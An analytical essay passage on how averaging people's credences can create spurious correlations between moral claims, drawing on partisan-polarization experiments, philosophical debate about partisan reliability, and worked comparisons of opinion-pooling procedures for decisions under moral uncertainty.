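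### An experiment with parallel worlds

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show whether the contents of a bundle could easily have been different. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested this by running the same process several times. In the first of their two experiments, they randomly assigned 2,271 Democrats and Republicans to ten separate "worlds" and asked for their opinions on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. In two of the worlds, people answered without knowing what others thought. In the other eight, they saw which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and their answers updated this information for the next person.

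Among people who identified strongly with a party, the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement differed by an average of 29 points in the worlds with social influence, compared with about 10 points in the worlds without it. Which party was more likely to agree with a statement was largely a matter of luck. Macy and colleagues found that 13 of the 20 issues had more support from Democrats in some worlds and more from Republicans in others.

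The correlations between issues were no more stable. Of the 190 pairs of issues, 129 had a significant correlation in at least one of the eight worlds, but on average the correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in those of another. For example, support for banning cryptocurrencies had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that life will be better in 100 years in one world, and of 0.20 in another. Someone who saw only one of these worlds might have invented a good explanation for the result there.

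The first ten people to answer had a large influence. The party gap among them correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without influence was a worse predictor. Macy and colleagues give its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. The correlation is probably 0.43, since 0.43 squared is about 0.18.

Their second experiment, with 2,310 people, limits how far this result extends. Participants first had to explain and predict which party would agree with a statement, with a $100 prize for correct predictions. Social influence was weaker, and the worlds without influence predicted the party gaps better (0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). So a bundle is less arbitrary when people attend more to an issue's content than to what others have said about it.

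The researchers also chose issues on which people had few existing opinions, showed statements in party colors, and asked participants to answer "as a" Democrat or Republican. They accept that strong religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on issues like reproductive rights. Their experiments show that opinions on different issues can become correlated without any underlying principle, but not that opinions on abortion and gun control became correlated that way.

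### Can one side be right about everything?

Joshi thinks bundles give committed partisans a reason to be less confident. A partisan who accepts one side's position on all nine claims in the survey must think that side is reliable about them. If the other side gives the opposite answers, the partisan must also think it is wrong about nearly all of them. Ignorance wouldn't explain this, because someone who guessed would be right about half the time. The other side would have to be "anti-reliable", or systematically drawn to false answers. It is hard to see what could have that effect on subjects as different as abortion and the minimum wage. An engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity would get many calculations wrong, but only calculations about the moon, so a single mistake of this kind wouldn't explain errors across unrelated subjects.

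Huemer had made a similar point about competence. If some people are generally good at finding the truth, their beliefs should cluster around the true answers, but this wouldn't explain a second cluster around the opposite answers.

The earlier survey illustrates how strong this argument can be. Of 100 people, 40 answered yes to both questions and 40 answered no to both. If the two questions have the same correct answer, 40% of people are wrong about both. But if everyone did at least as well as a coin toss on each question, and each person's errors on the two were unrelated, at most 25% would be wrong about both on average. With nine questions, at most 0.2% would be wrong about all nine. So some common influence must have affected many of the people who are wrong.

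A partisan could try to identify that influence. Joshi considers intelligence, distrust of experts and sensitivity to threats, and finds none convincing. The most promising candidate comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose surveys suggest that conservatives respond more than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. If these concerns distort moral judgment, conservatives could be wrong about the disputed issues while being right about much else, but if they reveal moral truths, liberals are the ones who are mistaken. Joshi worries that the difference comes from the questionnaire's design, for instance its use of chastity to measure concern for sanctity, but accepts that an argument of this kind might succeed.

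In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden replies that one side can be wrong about every disputed issue without being anti-reliable, because the two sides agree about so much else, such as the wrongness of slavery. People stop thinking of such questions as political once both sides agree on them. Hedden also offers a model in which belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. Everyone has the same better-than-even chance of being right about each question. Some people think independently, and others copy all their answers from a randomly chosen opinion leader. Among the independent thinkers, the most common set of answers is the entirely correct one, so a cluster forms around the truth. Copying creates the other clusters.

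A person with a 0.6 chance of being right on each of ten questions has only about a 0.006 chance of being right on all ten. For someone at the center of one of two clusters, the chance is about 0.5. Hedden points out that such clustering can make unrelated claims evidence for each other. If one of two opposed clusters has all the right answers, either cluster's view on abortion is true exactly when its view on guns is true. For anyone who accepts the model and knows of only two clusters, *s* is 1.

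But the independent thinkers in this model don't create the correlation that appears in surveys. Those who are right about abortion are no more likely to be right about guns, so without the copying the questions would not be correlated. The cluster around the truth can also be very faint. In the ten-question example, about 0.6% of the independent thinkers are right about everything, and about 0.4% give any particular set of answers with one mistake. A strong correlation in a survey is therefore better evidence of copying than of a cluster around the truth. Hedden also accepts that neither major party has to be that cluster, and notes Daniel Greco's suggestion that the parties' changes of position over time may be a reason to doubt that either is.

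In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén gives a different reply, about how individuals should decide whom to trust. If I believe that someone is wrong about climate change, I should suspect that they reasoned poorly or had misleading evidence. Either problem could also affect their view of vaccines, particularly if that view comes from the same news sources. I can therefore reasonably give their opinion about vaccines less weight than that of someone who agrees with me about the climate. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly attributes trust in fellow partisans to an inference that they are more likely to be right.

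Dellsén argues that this avoids Joshi's problem, because bad evidence can make people wrong about many subjects even if they have no strange attraction to falsehood. Trusting one side also doesn't require thinking it is always right. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time deserves trust every day, although some of the forecasts will be wrong.

The same kind of reweighting raises Ruth's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 when the board accepts A, but here each member does it privately, before anyone pools the opinions. If many people take their view of guns from those who agree with them about abortion, both parties can end up with a consistent bundle of views by reasoning in the same sensible way. An outsider can learn little about guns from the resulting correlation, because most of the opinions are copied from other people. Dellsén accepts that what is rational for each person can be bad for the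 community.

### Philosophers and their theories

Moral philosophers are a useful comparison because they are more likely than most people to have theories that connect their answers. The PhilPapers surveys ask professional philosophers for their views on many questions, and the answers are correlated too. In the 2009 survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers found that philosophers who think there are objective moral facts were much more likely than others to think that moral judgments express beliefs. Shared theory explains this easily, since there is little point in saying that moral judgments can be true if they aren't beliefs.

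For practical questions, an analyst could split the covariance by moral theory instead of by party. Suppose half of a panel are consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Their average credence is 0.8 both that eating meat is wrong and that rich people must give away much more money. The other half have an average credence of 0.4 in each claim. If there is no covariance within either half, the total covariance is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, all of which comes from the difference between the two halves' averages.

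This case has the same numbers as the split between two parties, but here the correlation might not be spurious. Consequentialism could connect eating meat with giving to charity, just as impartiality could connect A with B.

Philosophers differ in their politics as well as their theories, so the analyst would need to try splitting the panel both ways. If 90% of the panel support one party, w(1 − w) is 0.09, compared with 0.25 in an evenly divided group, so the gaps between parties in the abortion example would produce a covariance of 0.0225 instead of 0.0625. If such a one-sided panel had as strong a correlation as the public, party would be a less likely explanation.

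### When a party stands for a principle

Party membership can itself reflect a moral theory. Suppose people who believe in impartiality join the first party and people who reject it join the second, and that believing in impartiality leads people to accept both A and B. The whole covariance would then be attributed to party under the split, even though a single principle gives members of the first party a reason for both views.

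Joshi accepts that the problem for partisans disappears if one principle explains all their side's positions, but doubts that actual parties are like this. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off might support a higher minimum wage, or might oppose it because they believe it puts unskilled workers out of work. The principle settles the question only when combined with an economic claim, and the economic claims behind different policies are unrelated. Reducing nine issues to five principles does not help much either, because the partisan must then explain why the other side is wrong about all five.

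The split can also mislead when people choose parties to suit their existing views. Suppose a population is divided equally among people who say yes to both of two questions, yes only to the first, yes only to the second, and no to both, so that views on the two questions are unrelated. Everyone with at least one yes joins party X, and the rest join party Y. In party X, two-thirds say yes to each question but only a third say yes to both, so the covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. Party X has three-quarters of the population, so the part within parties is −0.083. The part between parties is +0.083. The split appears to show a sizable party effect, although party has changed nobody's mind and the overall correlation is zero.

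A covariance that lies entirely within parties isn't necessarily better evidence of a link between the questions, because religion, class or a habit of giving high numbers could produce it. The split shows how much of the correlation lies within parties, but explaining it takes other evidence, such as whether it reverses in other countries or whether people can say how the questions are connected.

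### Asking whether one answer would change the other

An analyst can also ask people directly whether they see a link between two claims, using a questionnaire that closely follows Dellsén's definition. Dellsén counts two claims as unrelated if learning that one is true would not in itself make the other more plausible, and notes that learning a claim is true differs from learning that a particular person believes it.

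People first give their credences in the two claims. They then imagine that an argument about abortion alone has made them certain that it should be legal, and say what their credence in strict gun control would be. Finally, they do the same for an argument that makes them certain it should not be legal. If *p* is a person's credence that abortion should be legal, and *u* and *v* are the two later answers, the person's own covariance is

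*p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*).

A member of the first party with credences of 0.8 and 0.7 who answers 0.7 both times sees no link between the questions. If the member instead answers 0.75 and then 0.5, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.04. These answers are consistent with the original credence in gun control, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. If all members had their own party's average credences and gave a first answer 0.25 higher than their second, their covariances would average about 0.046. The pool's covariance would then be about 0.109 instead of 0.0625, and the increase would come from the members' own views about the two questions.

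The questionnaire should also ask people who see a link why they do. Some may name a principle that supports both claims. Others may reason that if their party is right about abortion, it is probably right about guns. To test for this, a second version can ask people to imagine learning that one party is right about abortion. If their answers about guns change much more than in the first version, the link comes mostly from trust in the party. Including some pairs of claims that nobody could plausibly connect would also show how often people report a link merely because the survey asks about one.

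But people may not know what influences them. Joshi quotes a 2003 study by Geoffrey Cohen in which people's attitudes to a policy depended almost entirely on their party's stated position, though they denied that it had influenced them. A stronger test would be to give a random half of the participants a persuasive argument about abortion that doesn't mention guns or parties, then measure everyone's views on both subjects. If the argument changes views on abortion but not on guns, people are treating the questions as unrelated in practice. If views on both change, the analyst still has to find out whether a principle or a party connects them.

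Even an honest and accurate "no" doesn't rule out a connection that people have overlooked, such as a belief in impartiality that underlies Ruth's views on both animals and the far future. It also doesn't show whether people who are right about one question are more likely to be right about the other. But if most members of a group see no link, nobody can name a principle that connects the questions, and nearly all the covariance comes from differences between parties, the board should set *s* close to zero unless it has separate evidence that one party is more reliable on ethics.

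## Finding the decisions and updates that the correlation changes

Estimating *s* can take surveys and experiments, and many decisions don't depend on the correlation, so the board should first check whether its decision does.

### Separate stakes

Suppose a grant is worth *x* if A is true and, separately, *y* if B is true. If both are true it is worth *x* + *y*, and if neither is true it is worth nothing. Its expected value is

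*x*[P(A and B) + P(only A)] + *y*[P(A and B) + P(only B)] = *x*P(A) + *y*P(B).

The grant's expected value depends only on the two marginal credences. With *x* = 60 and *y* = 40, Ruth and Carl's average credences give it an expected value of 50, whether or not the board treats the claims as correlated.

The same reasoning shows how much the correlation matters for other options. Compared with independence, a covariance of *c* adds *c* to the credence in "both" and in "neither", and takes *c* from "only A" and from "only B". If an option is worth v₁₁ when both claims are true, v₁₀ when only A is, v₀₁ when only B is and v₀₀ when neither is, its expected value changes by

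*c* × (v₁₁ − v₁₀ − v₀₁ + v₀₀).

The expression in brackets is the interaction between the claims. When the stakes are separate, it is zero, so no correlation can change the expected value.

Peter Fishburn's 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* offers a way to check for an interaction without first assigning values. Fishburn uses "independence" in yet another sense, to mean indifference between certain pairs of gambles, and proves that anyone who is indifferent in this way values outcomes as a sum of separate parts. For A and B, the board could compare a coin toss between "both true" and "neither true" with a coin toss between "only A" and "only B". If it would be equally happy to hold the grant under either gamble, the interaction is zero.

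### A project that needs both claims

Suppose the board is considering a project to protect farm animals in the far future. It costs 30, and it is worth 100 if A and B are both true and nothing otherwise. The pool's credence that both are true is 0.41, so the expected gain is 41 − 30 = 11. If A and B were independent, the expected gain would be 25 − 30 = −5. The interaction is 100, so the difference of 16 is 100 times the covariance.

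The board only needs to judge whether *s* is above 0.3125, the point at which the project's expected value before costs, 25 + 16*s*, reaches 30. If the correlation comes mainly from a political bundle, the board should probably reject the project. A common principle behind Ruth's two views could justify accepting it.

The correlation changes the verdict only for costs between 25 and 41. At a cost of 50, the board would reject the project either way. Similarly, Tammet and colleagues point out that different pooling rules can give substantially different probabilities but lead to the same yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 1/2. A rule's good record at one threshold is therefore weak evidence that it will do well at another.

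A positive correlation can also lower a project's expected value. If a project is worth 100 when at least one of the claims is true, its expected value is 59 under the pooled credences and 75 if the claims are treated as independent. At a cost of 65, the board would fund it only if it ignored the correlation.

A board that knows only the average credence in each claim can't settle either case. According to Tammet and colleagues, the probability of "A or B" must be at least that of the likelier claim and at most the sum of the two claims' probabilities. If both credences are 0.5, the probability of "A or B" can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and that of "A and B" anything from 0 to 0.5. The expected gain from the far-future project could be anything from −30 to 20.

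In 2018, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, faced a similar problem with two disagreements much like those about A and B: whether to give animals significant moral weight, and whether to judge grants mainly by their effects on the long-term future. It listed all four combinations as worldviews, then decided it could treat the two long-term ones as almost the same because their practical implications were so similar. That left three worldviews to divide money between: long-term, near-term including animals, and near-term for humans only.

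Suppose a funder with the average of Ruth's and Carl's credences divides $100 million among these three in proportion to its credence in each. It uses A and B as rough stand-ins for the two disagreements.

| Worldview | State | Share using the pool | Share under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | B true | $50 million | $50 million |
| Near-term, including animals | Only A true | $9 million | $25 million |
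| Near-term, humans only | Neither true | $41 million | $25 million |

The correlation cuts funding for present-day animals by almost two-thirds, even though the average credence that animals matter equally is 0.5 in both columns. Open Philanthropy planned to consider its credences together with practical benefits and possible deals between the worldviews, and did not propose this formula.

### An argument about one claim

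An argument in ethics seldom makes anyone certain. A more realistic one might raise the board's credence in A from 0.5 to 0.9. Ordinary conditioning on A doesn't apply, because the board hasn't learned that A is true. The usual alternative is Jeffrey conditioning, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965. The board keeps its credences in B given A and in B given not-A, and combines them using its new credence in A, written P′(A):

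P′(B) = P(B given A) × P′(A) + P(B given not-A) × (1 − P′(A)).

In the pool this is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. Under independence both conditional credences are 0.5, so the result is also 0.5. The update multiplies the joint credences in the two states where A is true by 1.8 and those in the other two by 0.2, so the ratio within each pair stays the same.

| State | Pool before | Pool after |
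|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.41 | 0.738 |
| A true, B false | 0.09 | 0.162 |
| A false, B true | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| A false, B false | 0.41 | 0.082 |

In effect, the argument has raised Ruth's weight from 0.5 to 0.82.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) explain in *Jeffrey Pooling* when this rule gives the same answer as conditioning on everything one has learned. Once the truth of A is settled, the new information must have no further bearing on B. An argument that animals feel pain as intensely as humans do would probably meet this condition, but an argument that morality must be impartial would not, because it supports B directly as well as through A. For the second argument, the board would have to work out the effect on B separately.

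They mainly study someone who hears another person's opinion on one question, adjusts their own, and then uses Jeffrey conditioning to revise the rest of their credences. They prove that if people adjust by averaging, the result can depend on whose opinion they hear first. Suppose the board consults one specialist with a credence of 0.9 in A and another with a credence of 0.1 in B, and each time moves its own credence halfway to the specialist's.

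| Joint credences at the start | Specialist consulted first | Final credence in A | Final credence in B | Final credence in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Carl's pool | The one on A | 0.548 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| Ruth and Carl's pool | The one on B | 0.636 | 0.452 | 0.421 |
| Independent | Either | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.210 |

If the far-future project cost 40, a board using the pool would fund it after hearing the specialists in one order and reject it after hearing them in the other. If the board treated the claims as independent, the order would make no difference here, because each specialist would change its credence in only one claim.

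Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplying odds instead of averaging removes the dependence on order, and that it is the only rule meeting four fairly mild conditions that always does so. In this example, multiplying would leave the board at about 0.74 in A and 0.26 in B in either order. But it would not remove the correlation the board started with, so the opinion about B would still lower the board's credence in A, and the opinion about A would still raise its credence in B.

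### Risk and hedging

When the stakes on A and B are separate, the correlation doesn't change expected value, but it can still matter to a board that also dislikes risk. Suppose a fund is worth 50 if A is true plus 50 if B is true. Its expected value is 50 with or without the correlation, but the correlation widens the spread of possible results. In the pool, the fund has a 0.41 chance of being worth 100, a 0.41 chance of being worth nothing, and only a 0.18 chance of being worth 50. Under independence, the chances are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

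The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value, is

50² × 0.25 + 50² × 0.25 + 2 × 50 × 50 × *c* = 1250 + 5000*c*.

Dividing the 100 between the two claims gives a variance of 1250 if they are independent and 2050 in the pool. Putting it all on A would give 2500. Dividing the money therefore halves the variance under independence but removes only 18% of it in the pool.

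Suppose the board values each result at its square root, so that going from 50 to 100 matters less to it than going from 0 to 50. It would then pay up to 36.4 for the fund under independence, but only 28.9 using the pool. At a price of 32, it would therefore buy the fund if it assumed independence, but not if it used the pool. The stakes still add up in money, but the board's risk aversion makes them interact.

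People disagree about whether anyone should be risk-averse about moral uncertainty. One of the best-known approaches is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of how good an option is according to each moral theory, weighted by one's credence in each theory. This rule doesn't depend on variance, so a board that follows it can ignore the correlation when the stakes are separate, but not in the far-future project.

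### Negative correlations and long lists of questions

Averaging can also make two claims count as evidence against each other. This happens when we average the credences of Dana, who is confident in only one of the claims, and Omar, who is confident only in the other. Their pool has the same marginal credences as Ruth and Carl's, but its covariance is −0.16.

| | Ruth and Carl's pool | Independence | Dana and Omar's pool |
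|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from the far-future project | 11 | −5 | −21 |
| Credence in B after the argument about A | 0.756 | 0.5 | 0.244 |
| Variance of the divided fund | 2050 | 1250 | 450 |
| Highest price for the fund with square-root values | 28.9 | 36.4 | 44.9 |

In Dana and Omar's pool, the divided fund looks almost safe because it has a 0.82 chance of being worth exactly 50. That figure depends on one of them being right about both claims. If *s* is zero, the board is taking far more risk than it thinks.

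The effects grow with the number of questions. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.9 in each of ten claims and Carl has 0.1 in each, and both treat all ten as independent. The average credence in each claim is still 0.5. If the claims were independent at that credence, there would be an 89% chance that between three and seven of them are true. In the pool that chance is only 7%, and the rest is split equally between at least eight being true and at most two being true, so the pool resembles a choice between Ruth's complete outlook and Carl's. The pool's credence that all ten are true is 0.17, compared with about 0.001 under independence.

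Small disagreements can also have a large effect when there are many claims. If the two people have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in each of the ten claims, the covariance between any two claims is only 0.01, but the pool's credence that all ten are true is still about three times what it would be if the claims were independent.

The correlation also makes spreading money over more questions less effective at reducing risk. If the board divides a stake of 100 equally among *n* claims, the variance is 2500/*n* under independence, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With Ruth and Carl's credences, the variance is 1600 + 900/*n*, so it stays above 1600 however many moral questions the fund covers.

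### Dependence in models of moral uncertainty

Models of moral uncertainty usually assign credences to whole theories or worldviews, not to separate claims. Each theory implies answers to many questions, so the credences in theories determine how the answers are correlated.

For example, a tool from Rethink Priorities, a research organization, represents each worldview by how much importance it gives to different kinds of beneficiary, present and future individuals, avoiding harm or creating benefits, different sources of value, and risk. Users give each worldview delegates in a "moral parliament" in proportion to their credence in it, then choose a method for dividing money among charitable projects. The tool's version of Kantianism gives no moral weight to animals or to pleasure and pain, while its version of hedonistic consequentialism gives weight to both. If a user divides the delegates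 equally between these two worldviews, "animals matter" and "pleasure matters" become perfectly correlated. That correlation isn't spurious, because a theory on which pleasure is what matters gives a reason to care about any animal that can feel it.

The explanation is less clear when the credences come from a group. Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to represent the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarian consequentialism, and the researchers gave utilitarian worldviews two-thirds of the delegates. They note that the survey doesn't show how uncertain each respondent was. Any correlation in this parliament between views about animals and views about future people therefore depends on how the researchers defined the worldviews and how many people they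 assigned to each.

The results depended heavily on the decision method. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness sent the money to projects on shrimp welfare and AI, while approval voting and two methods based on bargaining or separate budgets spread it more widely. These comparisons all use the same worldviews, so they don't show how much the results depend on the correlations. A user could test that by adding the missing combinations of views, but even two settings for each of the five components would produce 32 worldviews.

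The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) warns against drawing practical conclusions from moral uncertainty one issue at a time, partly because of "interaction" effects between moral issues. This warning matters more when credences are pooled, because interactions make the joint credences relevant and averaging can distort them.

### What an AI system would use the credences for

An AI system that answers one moral question at a time needs only marginal credences. If a user asks whether animal suffering counts as much as human suffering, a system with Ruth and Carl's average credences can report 0.5 and ignore the correlation. But some questions that look like a single moral question depend on more than one. For example, whether to fund research on the welfare of farm animals in 2300 depends on both A and B, so it raises the same problem as the far-future project.

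A system that compares policies needs joint credences whenever a policy's value depends on a combination of answers, or when the system is risk-averse. Designs that assign credences to whole theories provide joint credences automatically. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), an agent looks for a compromise between several theories, each of which can give the future a different weight relative to the present. The designer sets the credences in these theories, for example by surveying the people affected.

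That agent's credences are fixed, so no argument can change its view of B by changing its view of A. The paper leaves to future research how an agent might revise its credences from experience. Szabo and Modgil adjust an agent's credences to the context. In one of their examples, an agent starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the view that some acts are right or wrong regardless of their results. When the agent evaluates one of two rooms, its credences change to about 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in deontology, but they stay the same for the other room. A shift this large would also change the agent's credence in any claim on which the two theories disagree, including claims unrelated to the rooms.

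The correlation matters most for a system that revises its moral views during a conversation. If it used Ruth and Carl's pool, a user who gave it a good argument about animals could raise its credence in B to 0.756 without mentioning the future. If the user asked why it had changed its mind about future people, the system could not cite any argument about them, only the fact that, among the people whose views it had averaged, those who were more confident about animals were also more confident about the future.

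## Choosing a pooling procedure that keeps agreed independence

If the correlation would change a decision and the board sees no good reason for it, the board needs another way to combine its members' credences. Several procedures keep A and B independent when every member treats them as independent, but they can produce different probabilities for the claims.

### Four procedures on one panel

Suppose Vera has credence 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B, and Hugo has 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B. Both treat the claims as independent, and their opinions count equally. (Ruth and Carl would make a poor test, because their credences are symmetrical around 0.5. All the procedures below except linear pooling would give each of their four states 0.25.)

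| State | Vera | Hugo | Average | Vera × Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B true | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.0432 |
| Only A true | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.0432 |
| Only B true | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.0112 |
| Neither true | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.0112 |

- Linear pooling uses the averages as they stand. The credence in A is 0.39 + 0.21 = 0.60 and the credence in B is 0.39 + 0.11 = 0.50. Independence would require 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for both, not 0.39.
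- Averaging each question and then multiplying gives (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60 for A, (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50 for B, and 0.30 for both.
- Geometric pooling takes the square root of each number in the last column, which gives 0.208, 0.208, 0.106 and 0.106. Dividing by their total of 0.627 gives 0.331, 0.331, 0.169 and 0.169.
- Multiplying odds divides the numbers in the last column by their own total, 0.1088, which gives 0.397, 0.397, 0.103 and 0.103. One can also work from the odds directly: Vera's odds on A are 9 to 1 and Hugo's are 3 to 7, so the product is 27 to 7.

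| Procedure | A | B | A and B | B given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.390 | 0.65 |
| Averaging each question, then multiplying | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.663 | 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| Multiplying odds | 0.794 | 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.5 |

Multiplying odds gives almost the same credence in "A and B" as linear pooling, but it does so by making the group more confident in A, whereas linear pooling makes A evidence for B.

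### Averaging the questions first

The second procedure is a simple case of what Dietrich and List (2017) call the premise-based approach in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The group chooses some claims as premises and pools each one using only the members' credences in that claim. It then sets its credences in compound claims to be consistent with the pooled ones. Dietrich and List think this matches the way individuals reason. To judge the chance of "rain or heat", a person would consider the chance of rain, the chance of heat, and whether the two are correlated.

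The group also needs an estimate of the correlation, and Dietrich and List suggest that it could pool the correlation coefficients implied by the members' own credences. Vera's and Hugo's coefficients are both zero, so the group multiplies its credences in A and B to get 0.30. If Hugo's credence in "A and B" were 0.10 instead of 0.06, his coefficient would be 0.22, the average would be 0.11, and the group's credence in both would rise to 0.327. This procedure doesn't use the between-person covariance, so a correlation that everyone thinks is negative stays negative.

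Averaging coefficients can produce negative credences when people think the claims are strongly linked. Suppose one person has credence 0.5 in each claim and thinks they are either both true or both false, so their coefficient is 1. Another has credence 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B and thinks that B implies A, so their coefficient is 0.11. The average credences are 0.7 and 0.3 and the average coefficient is 0.56, which makes the credence in "A and B" 0.327. This exceeds the credence in B alone, leaving −0.027 for "only B". The group would have to lower the coefficient until "only B" reaches zero, the credence both members give it.

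The result also depends on which claims the group chooses as premises. Dietrich and List say there is no purely formal test for which claims are basic. One could treat a claim as basic if a single sentence can express it without "and", "or" or "not", but which claims qualify would depend on the language. Suppose the board adds "A and B" to its premises because the far-future project depends on that claim. By one of Dietrich and List's theorems, if the group must also accept anything all its members are certain of, it can now pool its premises only by averaging, with the same set of member weights for every premise. This puts its credence in "A and B" back at 0.39 and restores the correlation.

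If A and B are the only premises, the board could even weight people differently on each question. With three-quarters of the weight on Vera for A and on Hugo for B, the group's credences would be 0.75 in A, 0.35 in B, and 0.2625 in both being true. This suits a panel of specialists, but it is unsafe when members see logical links between the questions. Suppose everyone agrees that two claims are either both true or both false, and two people have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in each. The same weights would give the group a credence of 0.7 in one claim and 0.3 in the other.

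The main drawback of multiplying is that it can override agreement about compound claims, as it did for Dana and Omar. If one person were certain that only A is true and another that only B is true, they would agree that A and B aren't both true, but the group would still give "A and B" a credence of 0.25. Dietrich and List reply that a consensus on a compound claim can be "spurious", because the members may not agree on its basis.

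### A fixed list of questions

Wagner extends the positive result to any fixed, finite list of questions, each of which may have more than two answers. Under restrictions on pooling that Wagner considers more reasonable than treating every state separately, a natural method preserves independence among the listed questions. It does so only for those questions, so a group that later adds another must pool again with the longer list.

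Pettigrew and Weisberg cite Wagner's 2011 paper as an earlier discussion of their own proposal, which combines adjusting one credence with Jeffrey conditioning. If Vera and Hugo follow it one question at a time, using each other's original credences, they keep A and B independent. Vera first lowers her credence in A from 0.9 to 0.6, the average of hers and Hugo's. Her credence in B is 0.8 whether she supposes A is true or false, so it doesn't change. She then lowers her credence in B to 0.5, which leaves her credence in A at 0.6, and ends with a credence of 0.30 that both are true. Hugo raises his credences in A and B and arrives at the same four joint credences.

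They would still disagree about anything not on the list, such as which of two versions of A is more plausible, because each person keeps their own view on those questions. The method is therefore better suited to people revising their own opinions than to a board that needs a single opinion on everything.

### Geometric pooling and multiplied odds

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* recommends choosing between geometric pooling and multiplication based on whether people's information is shared or private. Tammet and colleagues give more exact conditions. Multiplying odds is correct when both people's credences are calibrated, start from 0.5, and rest on independent evidence. Geometric pooling is correct when both people rely on the same evidence. It is also correct when their evidence is independent but both overstate it by squaring the odds, for example by reporting 16 to 1 when the evidence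 supports 4 to 1.

Multiplying people's odds can give badly wrong results when the method's conditions fail. Suppose Vera and Hugo both began with credences of 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B, and only Vera has learned anything since. Hugo's credences then add no information, so the group should adopt Vera's 0.9 and 0.8. The corrected formula does this by dividing out the extra copy of the shared starting odds. For A, it gives odds of (27/7) × (7/3) = 9, or a credence of 0.9, whereas multiplication without the correction gives 0.794. If two people had the same evidence and both had credence 0.9, multiplying their odds would give 0.988, even though the second person adds no evidence.

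*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* describes linear and geometric pooling as two ways of staying close to the members' credences. Both minimize an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of credences is from another and depends on the direction of measurement. The linear pool minimizes the divergence from the members to the group, and the geometric pool minimizes it from the group to the members. If we also require the group to treat A and B as independent, the part of the first divergence that the group can change depends only on its credence in each claim, so the best choice is to average the members' credences in each claim and multiply the averages. For the second divergence, the geometric pool remains the best choice because it already satisfies the requirement. The difference between 0.60 and 0.663 for A therefore comes from the direction of measurement,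 and independence alone gives no reason to prefer either.

Geometric pooling also preserves the direction of a correlation that everyone agrees on, as long as the group pools only the four combinations of A and B. In Jehle and Fitelson's example, both people think that A is slight evidence against B, but averaging their credences makes A evidence for B. Geometric pooling gives a credence of 0.550 in B, which falls to 0.512 given A.

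However, the results depend on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who both give "no rain" a credence of 0.5 but disagree about whether rain would be light or heavy. The group's credence in "no rain" is about 0.515 if it pools credences in "no rain", "light rain" and "heavy rain", but 0.5 if it pools only "rain" and "no rain".

This can make A and B correlated even if nobody raises a third question. Suppose the claim that animal suffering counts equally has two versions. In the first, a₁, it counts equally because suffering matters equally wherever it occurs. In the second, a₂, it counts equally because people owe something to the animals they live alongside. Petra thinks the two versions are equally likely, and that a₁ supports B as strongly as a₂ counts against it. Sam thinks a₁ is four times as likely as a₂, but that neither counts for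 or against B.

| State | Petra | Sam | Geometric mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.211 |
| a₁ and not B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| a₂ and B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| a₂ and not B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| Not A, but B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.263 |
| Neither A nor B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.263 |

Petra and Sam both have credence 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.25 in both, so each treats A and B as independent. The geometric means of their credences add up to 0.95. The pool's credence in B is therefore 0.50/0.95 = 0.526, and its credence in B given A is 0.25/0.45 = 0.556. In the pool, A slightly supports B, and the credence in B is higher than either member's.

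If the group pooled only the four combinations of A and B, each would get 0.25 and the problem would disappear. But the group's credence in B would then depend on whether anyone mentions the two versions. A group that uses geometric pooling should therefore fix its list of states in advance. It should also check whether anyone gives a state zero credence, because one such person can force the group to rule it out.

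### When everyone draws the same graph

A group with more than two questions may agree on a pattern of links between them. For example, its members might all think that A and B each depend on I, the claim that morality must be impartial, but are otherwise unconnected. A graph can record this pattern, with a point for each question and lines or arrows between those that are directly linked. It can also reduce how many numbers are needed to specify the group's probabilities. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, whose probabilities generally take 1,023 numbers to specify. If the graph has no more than two arrows pointing to any question, 40 numbers are enough.

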